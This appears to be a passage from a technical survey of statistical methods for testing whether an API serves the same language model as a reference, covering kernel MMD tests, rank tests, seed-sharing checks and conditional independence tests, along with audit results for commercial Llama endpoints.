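k̃(y, y′) = Σ_i 1{y_i = y′_i}

The Hamming kernel's average features are the probabilities of each token at each position, so they don't record which tokens occur together. Suppose A answers "red car" or "blue bike", each half of the time, and B answers "red bike" or "blue car", each half of the time. Both models begin with "red" half of the time and end with "car" half of the time, so the Hamming MMD is zero, although the models never give the same answer. The kernel misses the difference because it pools over the rest of the answer, which is the same problem as with pooled prompts. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this but use the kernel because most changes to a language model also shift the probabilities at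 single positions, and a test needs far fewer answers to detect such shifts.

Their simulations support choosing the Hamming test. In one comparison on Wikipedia passages in five languages, it detected 4-bit quantisation in 93% of runs, while the one-hot test did so in 5%, no better than chance. On coding prompts, the Hamming test reached 100%. The one-hot test reached 77%, probably because identical answers are more common there. A test based on the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other detected the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B in only 15% of runs.

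### What the simulations detected

The main simulations used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a 100-character Wikipedia passage in English, German, Spanish, French or Russian. Gao and colleagues sampled answers of up to 50 tokens at temperature 1 and repeated the simulations with ten different sets of 25 passages. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each model, the Hamming test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked versions. A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to generated text to recognise it later.

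The cases behind the median differ widely. The table gives the share of runs with a statistically significant difference at the 0.05 level. The last column compares each model with itself, so its values are false alarm rates.

| Model | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights | Watermark | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 93% | 79% | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 100% | 8% | 62% | 5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 100% | 100% | 97% | 7% |
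| Llama-3.1 70B | 100% | 100% | 54% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B | 89% | 30% | 72% | 4% |
| Gemma-2 9B | 12% | 6% | 43% | 6% |

Whether the test detected a change depended as much on the prompts as on the model. The test detected 8-bit quantisation in 11% of runs with English passages and in every run with French or Spanish ones. A tester who used only English prompts would usually have missed a change that French-speaking users would notice. Adding prompts also increased the test's power when the number of answers per prompt stayed at ten.

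The Hamming test was weakest at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights. Its power rose only slowly with more answers, while other tests could detect this change almost every time with a large enough sample. Gao and colleagues conclude that the Hamming kernel does not capture how the two precisions differ. This could happen if, as in the "red car" example, the outputs differ in how tokens combine but hardly differ at single positions.

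Small amounts of fine-tuning were easier to detect. The test distinguished Llama-3 8B's answers from the original model's in more than half of the runs after only 42 training steps on 1,000 examples with a very low learning rate.

To compare models from different companies, Gao and colleagues had to match characters instead of tokens, since each company divides text into tokens differently. Among 13 models, the test detected every swap in every run, except for some swaps within the Llama family. It detected Llama-3.1 70B in 75% of runs when Llama-3.1 8B was the reference, and 8B in 53% of runs when 70B was the reference. The distance between two models is the same in both directions, but the threshold for reporting a difference depends on which model is the reference, because it comes from simulations with that model.

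Matching characters reduces the test's power. Against the 4-bit version of Llama-3 8B, power fell from 93% to 38%, and raising it to 100% took 50 answers per prompt instead of ten.

### The audit of summer 2024

Gao and colleagues then tested nine companies' commercial endpoints for four Llama models. They accepted either 32-bit or 16-bit weights as faithful, so an endpoint failed only if its answers differed from both. The smaller models also received 20 coding tasks and 20 chat prompts with answers of up to 250 tokens. Each test used a significance level of 0.01, and an endpoint failed if at least five of ten repeated samples led to a rejection. Auditing the cheapest endpoint on all three sets of prompts cost less than two cents.

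The 11 endpoints that failed, out of 31, were all four at Amazon Bedrock, all four at Perplexity, two at Groq and one at Fireworks. Perplexity's answers differed most visibly from the reference model's. Given a passage to continue that cites a book of interviews, the reference model generated a different publisher and year from one answer to the next, while Perplexity's endpoint generated St. Martin's Press, New York, 1988, in all three published samples.

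An endpoint can fail the test without being worse than the reference. The Fireworks version of Llama-3.1 8B failed but solved 68% of the coding tasks, compared with 67% for the 32-bit reference. Perplexity's version solved 6%.

A pass also doesn't prove that an endpoint was faithful. The test was less sensitive because it flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both references at the stricter significance level. When Gao and colleagues ran the complete procedure on their own altered copies, it always flagged those with 4-bit weights. But it never flagged the 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B, and it flagged the 8-bit copy of Llama-3.1 8B in only 12% of runs. A company that served either model with 8-bit weights would probably have passed. The two references also differed in accuracy. Llama-3.1 8B solved 67% of the coding tasks with 32-bit weights and 39% with 16-bit weights. If that gap is real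 and not due to having only 20 tasks, an endpoint could lose 28 points of accuracy and still count as faithful. The results are for services in 2024, and later audits have examined newer ones.

### Ranking one answer against many

Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, treats the two models alike, but a tester who has a local copy of the advertised model pays only for the API's answers. Taking extra answers from this local reference model increased the test's power only slightly. The rank-based uniformity test by Zhu and colleagues uses the local copy much more heavily, taking 100 answers from it and one from the API for each prompt.

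The test first scores each answer by averaging the logarithms of its tokens' ranks. A token's rank is its place when the reference model orders all possible tokens at that position from most to least probable. An answer of two tokens with ranks 1 and 3 scores (log 1 + log 3)/2 = 0.55. Answers with many unlikely tokens score high. Zhu and colleagues compared five scores, including the log-probability of the answer, and found that the average log-rank best separated altered models from originals.

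The tester then finds the share of the 100 reference scores that lie below the API's score, and breaks ties at random. If 97 lie below it, the rank r is 0.97. When the API serves the advertised model, its answer is simply one more draw from the same distribution, so r is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever the prompt was. With n prompts, the tester sorts the ranks from smallest to largest, r_(1) to r_(n), and measures how far they are from an even spread with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

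ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ_i ((2i − 1)/(2n) − r_(i))²

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the Hamming MMD and with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The KS test pooled the same scores across prompts without ranking them first. Each method used up to 100 answers from the API, each at most 30 tokens long, in reply to messages real users had sent to ChatGPT. A simulated dishonest provider sent a share q of the requests to an altered model, and the table gives the average power as q runs from 0 to 1. A test that rejected 5% of the time regardless of the data would score 0.05.

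| Altered model | Rank test | Hamming MMD | KS on pooled scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma-2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama-3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

Both tests start from the same scores, so the gap between the first and last columns shows what conditioning on the prompt contributes. Some prompts lead to more predictable answers than others, and when the scores are pooled, this variation hides the small shift that quantisation causes. The KS test also assumes that its two samples are independent, but both come from the same prompts. This probably explains why it raised false alarms in fewer than 0.5% of runs at the 5% significance level.

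The comparison between the rank test and MMD is less clear. Both used 100 API requests, but the rank test spread them over 100 prompts and had 10,000 reference answers, while MMD used ten prompts and 100 reference answers. Part of the rank test's advantage may come from its wider range of prompts. No method detected 8-bit weights in Gemma or Mistral. Hidden system prompts meant to remove a model's safeguards were much easier to detect, and the rank test scored between 0.86 and 0.90 on them.

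Pooling the ranks can let opposite differences on different prompts cancel, which conditioning on the prompt had prevented. Suppose the API's answers rank in the upper half on every medical prompt and in the lower half on every legal prompt, spread evenly within each half. With equal numbers of both prompts, the pooled ranks look uniform, and the test almost never rejects. Zhu and colleagues prove that uniform ranks imply equal distributions if every answer has a different score, but only for a single prompt. A tester who suspects opposite differences can test groups of prompts separately. The score also loses information, since different answers can have the same average log-rank.

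Ignoring some differences can be an advantage for a test. On one Hugging Face endpoint, MMD rejected in every run and the rank test in 19% of runs. The endpoint left out the space at the start of each answer, which moved every character one position to the left, so the Hamming kernel found few matches. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD rejected in 21% of runs. MMD had detected a real difference from the reference strings, but few users would care about a missing space at the start of an answer.

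Sending each prompt only once also helps conceal the test. A provider can recognise a tester who sends the same prompt ten times and route those requests to the genuine model. The rank test's requests look like ordinary traffic, although Zhu and colleagues did not try the test against a provider who knows the method. The test needs only text from the API, sampled with the same decoding settings as the local copy.

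### Sharing the random seed

All of these tests need so many answers because a model's answers to the same prompt vary randomly. *DiFR* removes most of this randomness. Sampling software gets its random numbers from a generator that always produces the same sequence from the same starting number, called the seed. If the provider reveals the seed, the tester can work out which token the advertised model should have chosen at each step.

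The method relies on a common way of sampling called the Gumbel-max trick. For each candidate token i, the software draws a random number g_i from the Gumbel distribution, then picks the token with the largest value of s_i + T·g_i, where s_i is the model's score for the token and T is now the temperature. This gives every token the same probability as the usual formula. Suppose the scores for "seven" and "three" are 2.0 and 1.0, the temperature is 1, and the seed produces 0.1 and 0.9. The totals are 2.1 and 1.9, so the model outputs "seven". With the same seed, a quantised copy with scores of 1.8 and 1.2 gets totals of 1.9 and 2.1, so it outputs "three".

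The tester feeds the provider's complete answer through a trusted copy of the model in a single pass, which is much faster than generating text. At each position, the tester recreates the random numbers and subtracts the total of the provider's token from the total of the token the trusted copy would have chosen. The difference is 2.1 − 1.9 = 0.2 in the example, and zero whenever the two tokens are the same. The test statistic is the average of these differences over many tokens, with extreme values capped.

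More than 98% of an honest provider's tokens match, but not all of them, because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The tester therefore needs honest runs to establish how large the average can get without tampering. *DiFR* measures success by the AUC, the probability that a batch of tokens from an altered set-up scores higher than a batch from an honest one. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of its three models, the AUC for detecting 4-bit weights exceeded 0.999 with 300 tokens. The rank test used up to 3,000 tokens from the API, and Gao and colleagues' main simulations used up to 12,500, although the three works tested different models.

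Smaller changes took more tokens to detect. Detecting 8-bit storage of the model's intermediate results for earlier tokens with an AUC above 0.99 took about 3,000 tokens. For a temperature increase from 1.0 to 1.1, the AUC was only 0.77 after 10,000 tokens when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware. A simpler statistic that does not need the seed, the average negative log-probability of the tokens, detected the temperature change reliably.

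But a dishonest provider can manipulate this simpler statistic. *DiFR* adjusted the temperature of a 4-bit model until its average log-probability matched the original's, and detection fell almost to chance, while the comparison with a shared seed still worked. *DiFR* presents this as a weakness of tests that compare distributions in general, but the experiment covered only a single average, and a test of the full spread of ranks, such as Zhu and colleagues', could still detect the change.

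The honest runs also define the null hypothesis, so the tester has to decide which runs to include. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, one widely used library produced differences about as large as those from storing intermediate results in 8 bits. *DiFR* excluded that library from its main honest set because accepting it would mean accepting 8-bit storage too.

This method requires more cooperation than the others. The tester needs the weights and the provider's exact sampling procedure, and the provider has to let customers set the seed. Greedy decoding needs no seed, and *DiFR* used it in a small check of five public providers in November 2025. But a dishonest provider could run the genuine model for greedy requests and a cheaper one for everything else.

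The rank test and *DiFR* can't be used if neither developer has published its model's weights. The tester can still collect text from both models and compare it using an MMD and a within-prompt shuffle, but with Gao and colleagues' kernel, the tester has to pay for several answers to every prompt.

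## Using similarity between prompts in the test

Suppose a tester sends each of 1,000 prompts from real conversations once to model A and once to model B. Model A refuses a question about the maximum dose of ibuprofen, and model B answers it. This one disagreement is weak evidence that the models differ, but the evidence is much stronger if A also refuses and B also answers similar questions about paracetamol, aspirin and codeine. Gao and colleagues' kernel has no power here because each model answers each prompt only once. To combine disagreements across similar prompts, the test needs a prompt kernel, which scores how similar two prompts are.

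### The prompt kernel

The average feature vector μ_A(x) of model A's answers to prompt x is called a conditional mean embedding. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (Park and Muandet, 2020) treats it as a random quantity, because its value depends on which prompt occurs, and derives a conditional version of the MMD from it. The difference between the two models' embeddings is δ(x) = μ_A(x) − μ_B(x). With a universal answer kernel, the models have no conditional difference exactly when δ(x) is zero for almost every prompt.

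A product kernel scores two pairs of prompt and answer by multiplying the similarity of the prompts, k(x, x′), by the similarity of the answers, k̃(y, y′). Let φ(x) be the features of a prompt and ψ(y) those of an answer. The features of the pair are all the products of one prompt feature and one answer feature, written φ(x) ⊗ ψ(y). If both models receive prompts from the same distribution, their average features are E[φ(X) ⊗ μ_A(X)] and E[φ(X) ⊗ μ_B(X)]. Subtracting one from the other and squaring the length gives

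D = ‖E[φ(X) ⊗ δ(X)]‖² = E[k(X, X′) ⟨δ(X), δ(X′)⟩]

where X and X′ are two independently drawn prompts and ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product.

The prompt kernel k determines what D measures. If k is 1 for every pair of prompts, D is ‖E[δ(X)]‖², the pooled squared MMD. If k is 1 for identical prompts and 0 otherwise, D is Σ_x π(x)²‖δ(x)‖², the per-prompt comparison in Model Equality Testing. Most useful kernels lie between these extremes.

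For the two models that refuse opposite topics, δ has opposite signs on medical and legal prompts, so the inner product is 1.28 for two prompts on the same topic and −1.28 for two on different topics. Let k be 1 within a topic and s between topics. Two random prompts share a topic half of the time, so

D = ½ × 1.28 − ½ × s × 1.28 = 0.64(1 − s)

At s = 1 the kernel treats all prompts as identical, and D is 0. At s = 0.9, D is 0.064, a tenth of its value at s = 0. If A instead refused 90% of prompts on both topics and B refused 10% on both, δ would be the same everywhere and D would be 0.64(1 + s). Counting two prompts as similar therefore increases D when the models differ in the same way on both prompts, and reduces it when they differ in opposite ways.

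To estimate D from one answer per model and prompt, let d_i be the features of A's answer to prompt x_i minus those of B's answer. The tester averages over all pairs of different prompts:

D̂ = Σ_{i≠j} k(x_i, x_j) ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ / (n(n − 1))

⟨d_i, d_j⟩ = k̃(a_i, a_j) + k̃(b_i, b_j) − k̃(a_i, b_j) − k̃(b_i, a_j)

If A refused both the ibuprofen and aspirin questions and B answered both, the inner product is 2. If A instead answered the aspirin question and B refused it, the inner product is −2.

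Swapping the two answers to a prompt reverses the sign of d_i, so the within-prompt shuffle amounts to giving each d_i a random sign and recomputing D̂. The resulting p-value keeps the false-positive rate at or below the chosen level for any prompt kernel, so a badly chosen kernel only reduces the test's power.

### Kernel tests of conditional independence

If the tester sends each prompt to only one of the models, there are no pairs of answers to subtract. The tester can then ask whether the output Y is independent of the model identity M given the prompt X. The best-known kernel test for this is KCI, the kernel-based conditional independence test, which *Kernel-based Conditional Independence Test and Application in Causal Discovery* (2012) introduced. It predicts M from the prompt, predicts the answer's features from the prompt, and checks whether the two prediction errors are still related.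 He, Pogodin and colleagues (2025), in *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice*, write the quantity behind it in a form that, for two models, becomes

C = E[(M − E[M|X]) (ψ(Y) − E[ψ(Y)|X]) ⊗ φ(X)]

with M equal to 1 for model A and 0 for model B. The test statistic estimates ‖C‖². With rich enough kernels, this is zero only if M and Y are independent given X.

Suppose a fair coin chose the model for each prompt. Then E[M|X] is ½, and M − ½ is ½ for A and −½ for B. For a fixed prompt x,

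E[(M − ½) ψ(Y) | x] = ½ × ½ × μ_A(x) − ½ × ½ × μ_B(x) = δ(x)/4

Subtracting the predicted features of the answer changes nothing here, because M − ½ averages zero on every prompt. So C is E[δ(X) ⊗ φ(X)]/4, and

‖C‖² = D/16

KCI and the two-sample comparison with a product kernel thus measure the same thing. If the tester randomly sends each prompt to A with probability p, the factor 1/16 becomes p²(1 − p)², which is about 1/39 when p = 0.2.

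The test needs the prompt features φ(X). Without them, the squared length is ‖E[δ(X)]‖²/16, the pooled squared MMD divided by 16, which is zero for the opposite models. A popular simpler test, the Generalised Covariance Measure, has the same weakness because it averages the product of the two prediction errors over all values of the conditioning variable. He and colleagues built an example in which the covariance of two variables follows a sine wave as the conditioning variable changes. The simpler test cannot detect this covariance because it averages to zero.

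### Errors in the predictions

KCI has a reputation for false alarms. In most applications nobody knows E[M|X] or E[ψ(Y)|X], so the researcher estimates both, usually with kernel ridge regression. For a new prompt x, this method predicts

μ̂(x) = Σ_i w_i(x) ψ(y_i), where w(x) = (K_X + λmI)⁻¹ k_X(x)

Here K_X holds the similarities among m training prompts, k_X(x) holds their similarities to x, and λ controls the smoothing. The prediction is a weighted sum of the features of the training prompts' answers. *Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (Pogodin, Schrab and colleagues, 2024) notes that with rich kernels the error shrinks no faster than m^(-1/4), so halving it takes at least 16 times as much data.

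Let e_M(x) and e_Y(x) be the errors in the two predictions. If the null hypothesis is true, the statistic should estimate zero, but Pogodin and colleagues show that it estimates

E[k(X, X′) e_M(X) e_M(X′) ⟨e_Y(X), e_Y(X′)⟩]

Both errors usually change smoothly from one prompt to the next, so for similar prompts e_M(X) and e_M(X′) tend to have the same sign and the inner product tends to be positive. The whole expression then tends to be positive, which looks like a difference between the models. More test data makes this worse unless the predictions also improve, because the rejection threshold shrinks while the error stays the same. In one of He and colleagues' simulations, the false alarm rate was 21% when the predictions and the dependence under study involved the same coordinate of the conditioning variable, and 10% when they involved separate coordinates.

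Recent variants try to reduce this error. Pogodin and colleagues' SplitKCI fits one of the two predictions twice, on separate halves of the data, so that the errors of the two copies are less related. *The Generalised Kernel Covariance Measure* (Bergen, Sejdinovic and Didelez, 2026) allows any regression method. It reports that kernel ridge regression is slow when properly tuned and gives unreliable false alarm rates when not, and that methods based on decision trees often did better in simulations.

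If the tester assigns labels by tossing a coin, the probability of each label is known, so e_M is zero and the expression above is zero, however poor the prediction of the answers is. The prediction is then optional, but it can still reduce noise. For example, if a model refuses 90% of medical prompts and 10% of legal ones, and the two topics are equally common, knowing the topic cuts the variance of a single refusal record from 0.25 to 0.09.

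He and colleagues also prove that if both conditional averages are known, a test based on KCI has a guaranteed level in finite samples. Their threshold was chosen for the proof and is very cautious. For the opposite models with s = 0, ‖C‖² is 0.04, and the threshold falls below this value only at about 120,000 answers. Simulating new coin tosses gives the same guarantee and can detect this difference with a few dozen answers.

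### Stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough

A tester who pays for every answer may want to check the results as they arrive and stop early. Checking an ordinary p-value repeatedly raises the false alarm rate. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, avoid this by turning the test into a series of bets with imaginary money. The tester starts with wealth W_0 = 1 and, before each new observation, stakes a share λ of it on a payoff f whose average is at most zero under the null hypothesis:

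W_t = W_{t−1}(1 + λf_t)

If the null hypothesis is true, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level as soon as the wealth reaches 20.

When a fair coin assigns the models, a tester can bet on which model wrote each answer, guessing from the prompt and the answer. If the models do not differ, no strategy is right more than half of the time on average. With the opposite models, guessing A for refused medical prompts and answered legal ones, and B otherwise, is right 90% of the time. A tester who stakes 80% of the wealth on each guess multiplies it by 1.8 when right and by 0.2 when wrong. The wealth then grows by 0.53 bits per prompt on average, which equals I(M;Y|X) for these models. Reaching a wealth of 20 takes 4.3 bits, or about eight prompts. A tester who does not know the pattern in advance needs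 more prompts, because they have to learn it from earlier answers.

He and Sutherland bet on the KCI statistic instead of a guess. They compare each new batch with all earlier data and divide the result by the statistic's size in that earlier data, so that the wealth also grows when the difference is small. Existing betting tests for conditional independence typically need the exact probability of each label, but this one is designed to work with an estimate. However, its guarantee is exact only if the average payoff under the null hypothesis can be computed exactly, and in practice they approximate that average with a normal distribution. The simpler bets keep their exact guarantee when the coin's probabilities are known.

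### ECMMD and nearest neighbours

D compares δ on one prompt with δ on another, so differences in opposite directions can partly cancel. The ECMMD, which is E[‖δ(X)‖²] in this notation, compares δ on each prompt only with itself.

Chatterjee, Niu and Bhattacharya (2024), in *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors*, who write this quantity as ECMMD², prove that with a universal answer kernel it is zero exactly when the two conditional distributions are equal for almost every prompt. For the opposite models it is 1.28 whatever the similarity between topics. They also express it through kernel values alone:

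ECMMD = E[k̃(a, a′) + k̃(b, b′) − k̃(a, b′) − k̃(a′, b)]

where (a, b) and (a′, b′) are two independent pairs of answers to the same prompt. If every prompt has only one pair, the tester has to take the second pair from somewhere else. Chatterjee and colleagues take it from the K prompts nearest to x_i, a set written N(i):

estimate = (1/(nK)) Σ_i Σ_{j∈N(i)} ⟨d_i, d_j⟩

Up to a constant, this estimate is D̂ with a prompt kernel that is 1 for neighbours and 0 for all other prompts. As the number of prompts grows, each prompt's neighbours get closer to it, ⟨δ(x_i), δ(x_j)⟩ approaches ‖δ(x_i)‖², and the estimate converges to the ECMMD.

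Using only neighbours also saves computing time. With 10,000 prompts and K = 20, the test requires 200,000 inner products, compared with about 50 million for all pairs. Chatterjee and colleagues give the total running time, including the search for neighbours, as on the order of Kn log n.

If the models do not differ, each ⟨d_i, d_j⟩ averages exactly zero, even when the neighbours are poorly chosen. Most tests that smooth over the conditioning variable lack this property. Yan and Zhang, for example, smooth over the inputs of two separately collected samples and measure the difference with an energy distance, which uses the distances between outputs. Their smoothing error is not negligible when the input has four or more dimensions, and computing time grows with the fourth power of the sample size. Chatterjee and colleagues' method avoids this error because both models answer the same prompts.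 Lee and colleagues point out that this method is therefore not directly comparable with tests for separately collected samples.

Under the null hypothesis, the estimate multiplied by √(nK) and divided by its estimated standard deviation approaches a standard normal distribution. The tester can therefore reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level when the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96, without shuffling. The theorem requires K to grow more slowly than the 44th root of n, which is below 2 for any realistic number of prompts. It covers a fixed K as n grows without limit, but gives little assurance for 25 neighbours among 100 prompts. In simulations with n = 100 and K of 15 or 25, however, the false alarm rates were between 3.2% and 6.6%, close to the intended 5%.

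### Resampling from a reference model

Chatterjee and colleagues also have a version with a guaranteed level in finite samples, for testers who can sample freely from one of the models, such as those auditing an API against a trusted local copy. For each prompt, the tester draws M + 1 answers from the copy, where M is now a number of samples, and sets one aside as a fixed partner. The tester computes the observed statistic by pairing the partner with the API's answer, then pairs the partner with each of the other M answers in turn to get M values of the statistic for two samples from the same model. The p-value is computed as in a permutation test, with these M values in place of the reshuffled ones and signs ignored. At the 0.05 level, 20 such answers per prompt are enough for the power to approach 1 as the number of prompts grows.

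The neighbour statistic keeps opposite shifts on medical and legal prompts from cancelling out, as long as most neighbours of a medical prompt are also medical. Zhu and colleagues' rank test uses the same kind of data but lacks this property. The neighbour statistic's p-value depends on which reference answers the tester happened to draw. Chatterjee and colleagues make it more stable by averaging over the reference answers, but this means relying on a normal approximation again.

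Chatterjee and colleagues tried the test on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. If a classifier is calibrated, 70% of the pictures it rates as 70% likely to show a bird do show one. To test calibration, they used the predicted probability in place of the prompt. One "model" draws a label from that probability, and the other supplies the true label. With 1,000 pictures of birds and cats and K between 60 and 120, the test rejected calibration in all 100 runs. After they corrected the probabilities using separate data, it rejected calibration in 5% to 8% of runs. For cats and dogs, the rejection rate fell from 100% to between 13% and 17%, so the correction may have left some miscalibration.

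This is an easy case for nearest neighbours, because with two classes the conditioning variable is a single number. In another experiment the conditioning variable was a galaxy image of 20 by 20 pixels, but the simulator varied only an angle and a shape ratio. Prompts differ in far more ways, so we cannot tell from these experiments how well nearest neighbours work for prompts.

### When similar prompts get different answers

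Using similarity between prompts helps only if δ changes little between similar prompts. *Measuring Differences between Conditional Distributions using Kernel Embeddings* (2026) includes a similar condition among its assumptions, that the conditional distribution is smooth enough relative to the kernel and the distribution of inputs. Language models can violate this condition, since adding "not" to a question or a trigger phrase to a request can change the answer completely.

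He and colleagues describe an extreme case in which two quantities each equal the thirtieth decimal digit of a third number, plus separate noise. The two are independent given that number, but a test that cannot resolve the thirtieth digit will find them strongly related. Something similar can happen in a log of conversations if one app ends every prompt with a full stop and mostly uses model A, while another leaves it out and mostly uses model B. If A and B are copies of a model that reacts to the full stop, a prompt kernel that ignores punctuation leads to a false alarm. Sending every prompt to both models, or choosing the model for each prompt by coin toss, prevents this because the full stop is then unrelated to model identity.

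A controlled experiment can still miss a real difference. Suppose B behaves like A except on the 1% of prompts that contain a trigger phrase, where B always refuses and A never does. On those prompts ‖δ‖² is 2, so the ECMMD is 0.01 × 2 = 0.02. If the phrase has no effect on which prompts count as neighbours, only 1% of a triggered prompt's neighbours contain it, and the estimate averages 0.01 × 0.01 × 2 = 0.0002. This equals the pooled squared MMD, so using neighbours gains nothing. The estimate can recover the full 0.02 if the prompt features place all triggered prompts together and K is small enough. Among 1,000 prompts only ten are triggered, so with K = 60 at most nine of a triggered prompt's neighbours can be triggered too, and the estimate averages at most 0.003.

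Testers would typically compute prompt similarity with an embedding model, a neural network that turns texts into vectors so that texts with related meanings lie close together. Such vectors work well for differences that follow topics, but two questions that differ only in a negation may also lie close together. If two prompts have identical vectors, no kernel width can separate them. A tester can add a second kernel built from features such as the language, the length, or the presence of certain words. D is linear in the prompt kernel, so the D of a sum of two kernels is the sum of their two D values. Neither value can be negative, so a difference that appears under only one kernel still adds to the total, although the extra kernel also adds noise.

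The tester can check the assumption by sending a few prompts and slightly reworded versions to both models many times. If ⟨δ(x), δ(x′)⟩ for a prompt and its rewording is close to ‖δ(x)‖², evidence from one also applies to the other. If it is near zero or negative, the kernel should treat the two as different.

### Choosing the kernel width

With the Gaussian kernel exp(−‖x − x′‖²/(2ℓ²)) on the prompt vectors, the width ℓ sets how far apart two prompts can be and still count as similar. Opposite differences can cancel if ℓ is too large, and few pairs are left to average if it is too small. Suppose one model refuses 55% of medical prompts and 45% of legal ones, the other model does the reverse, and each answers 500 prompts on each topic once. Suppose also that the prompt kernel is 1 for prompts on the same topic and 0 for prompts on different topics. The approximate power of the sign-swapping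 test at the 0.05 level is as follows.

| Groups in the prompt kernel | Power |
|---|---|
| One group of 1,000 | 5% |
| The two topics, 500 prompts each | 98% |
| 100 groups of ten, each within one topic | 35% |
| 500 pairs, each within one topic | 11% |

He et al. show that a prompt kernel that is good for predicting the answers can be very poor at detecting dependence. Researchers using KCI often assumed it would be good at both and reused the kernel from the regression step. For example, both models' refusals may vary slowly across broad topics while the difference between them varies quickly within a topic, so the two patterns need different kernel widths. In He et al.'s sine wave example, the best width depends on how fast the wave oscillates, and the test has low power at widths above or below it.

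Their remedy is to try several widths on one part of the data, pick the one with the largest ratio of the statistic to its standard deviation, and run the test on the rest. This raised the power, but also the false alarm rate when the regressions had little training data, because the search tended to select widths at which the statistic reflected regression errors. Splitting the data does not prevent this, since both parts use the same faulty regressions. The problem disappears when the tester can recompute the statistic with swapped answers or new coin tosses, because these give the correct threshold for whichever width is selected.

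Choosing the number of neighbours K requires the same care. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the power output of two wind turbines over 475 days, given the weather at each. The p-value was between 0.080 and 0.124 for K from 20 to 35, but 0.037 for K = 40 and 0.046 for K = 45. Someone who tried all six values and kept the smallest p-value would report a difference too often. A tester with paired answers can search over K or ℓ by taking the largest standardised statistic among the candidates, as long as they repeat the whole search for every random swap of the answers.

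## Comparing models from logs with different prompts

An analyst who has only two logs of past conversations cannot swap paired answers and recompute the statistic, because somebody else chose the prompts, most prompts occur once, and each usually went to only one model. The logs also contain different mixtures of prompts, like those of the hospital and the law firm, and nobody recorded how likely a given prompt was to go to A rather than B. The analyst must therefore make assumptions to separate differences between the models from differences between their users' prompts.

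### No test works without assumptions

Lee and colleagues prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. Their theorem treats prompts and answers as vectors with a joint probability density and assumes nothing else about the distributions. Any test that keeps its false alarm rate at or below 5% for every pair of models that do not differ, whatever the two prompt distributions are, has at most 5% power against any conditional difference. This holds however large the difference is and however long the logs are, so the test detects differences no better than ignoring the data and reporting one at random 5% of the time.

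The proof starts with models that differ and alters the data slightly so that the difference disappears. Suppose prompts and answers are numbers between 0 and 1, and one record has the prompt 0.478 and the answer 0.31. The proof keeps the first two digits of the prompt, replaces the third with the first digit of the answer, and draws the remaining digits at random, which gives a prompt such as 0.4736. It then redraws the answer at random between 0.3 and 0.4. Once every record has been altered this way, the third digit of the prompt determines the range of the answer, and within that range the answer has the same distribution for both models. The null hypothesis is therefore true, because once the altered prompt is known, the model's identity gives no further information about the answer.

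The alteration moves each prompt by at most 0.01 and each answer by at most 0.1, and finer divisions make these changes arbitrarily small. A valid test rejects the altered data at most 5% of the time, so if it cannot distinguish the altered data from the original, it also rejects the original at most 5% of the time. A tester could inspect the third digit, but a prompt's digits can encode an answer in so many ways that any given test fails to detect at least one of them.

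In text, details of wording play the role of the digits. Suppose A refused 90% of the ibuprofen questions in its log and B refused 10%. The models may differ, or they may be copies of one model that reacts to a small feature of phrasing, such as the full stop in the earlier example, and A's users may use that feature more often. The theorem does not strictly apply to real prompts, because they are strings, but when no prompt repeats, the analyst faces the same two explanations.

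Shah and Peters (2020) had already proved the corresponding result for conditional independence in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*. Their proof assumes that each record's label is random, whereas two logs have fixed lengths. Lee and colleagues extend the result to fixed lengths by contradiction. If a good test for two logs of fixed length existed, one could draw a very large number of randomly labelled records and run the test on the first n_A from A and the first n_B from B. This would be a valid test of conditional independence with practically the same power, which Shah and Peters had ruled out.

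### What gives a test power again

In the altered data, the two prompt distributions differ. If A's answers tend to be larger than B's, A's altered prompts have larger third digits. A tester who knows that both models received prompts from the same distribution can rule out this explanation. Joint equality and conditional equality are then the same hypothesis, and shuffling whole records between the models gives a valid test with power. The tester must know this from how the prompts were assigned. Similar-looking logs are not enough, because the relevant details may be too fine to see.

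Known assignment probabilities help in the same way. Some services use a router, a program that sends each request to one of several models. If the router sent medical prompts to A with probability 0.9 and recorded that probability, the analyst can redraw the labels with the same probabilities, as in the test with the biased coin. The theorem also doesn't apply to prompts that occur several times in both logs, because the analyst can shuffle the labels among the outputs for each prompt, but the result then covers only those prompts.

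Without such knowledge, the analyst has to restrict the possible distributions. A common restriction is that similar prompts get similar distributions of answers (smoothness), which rules out a model whose answers change with the third digit. Another is that the ratio between the two prompt distributions is simple enough to estimate well. Lee and colleagues develop two approaches, one that adopts the assumptions of an existing conditional independence test and one that relies on the ratio.

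### Converting a conditional independence test

The conversion mentioned earlier discards some records to make the number from each model random. If there are n records, n_A of them from A, the analyst chooses a slightly smaller total ñ and draws the number to keep from A from a binomial distribution with ñ trials and success probability n_A/n. The rest of the ñ records come from B. The analyst mixes the chosen records and runs the test on them. If either log has too few records to match the draw, the analyst reports no difference.

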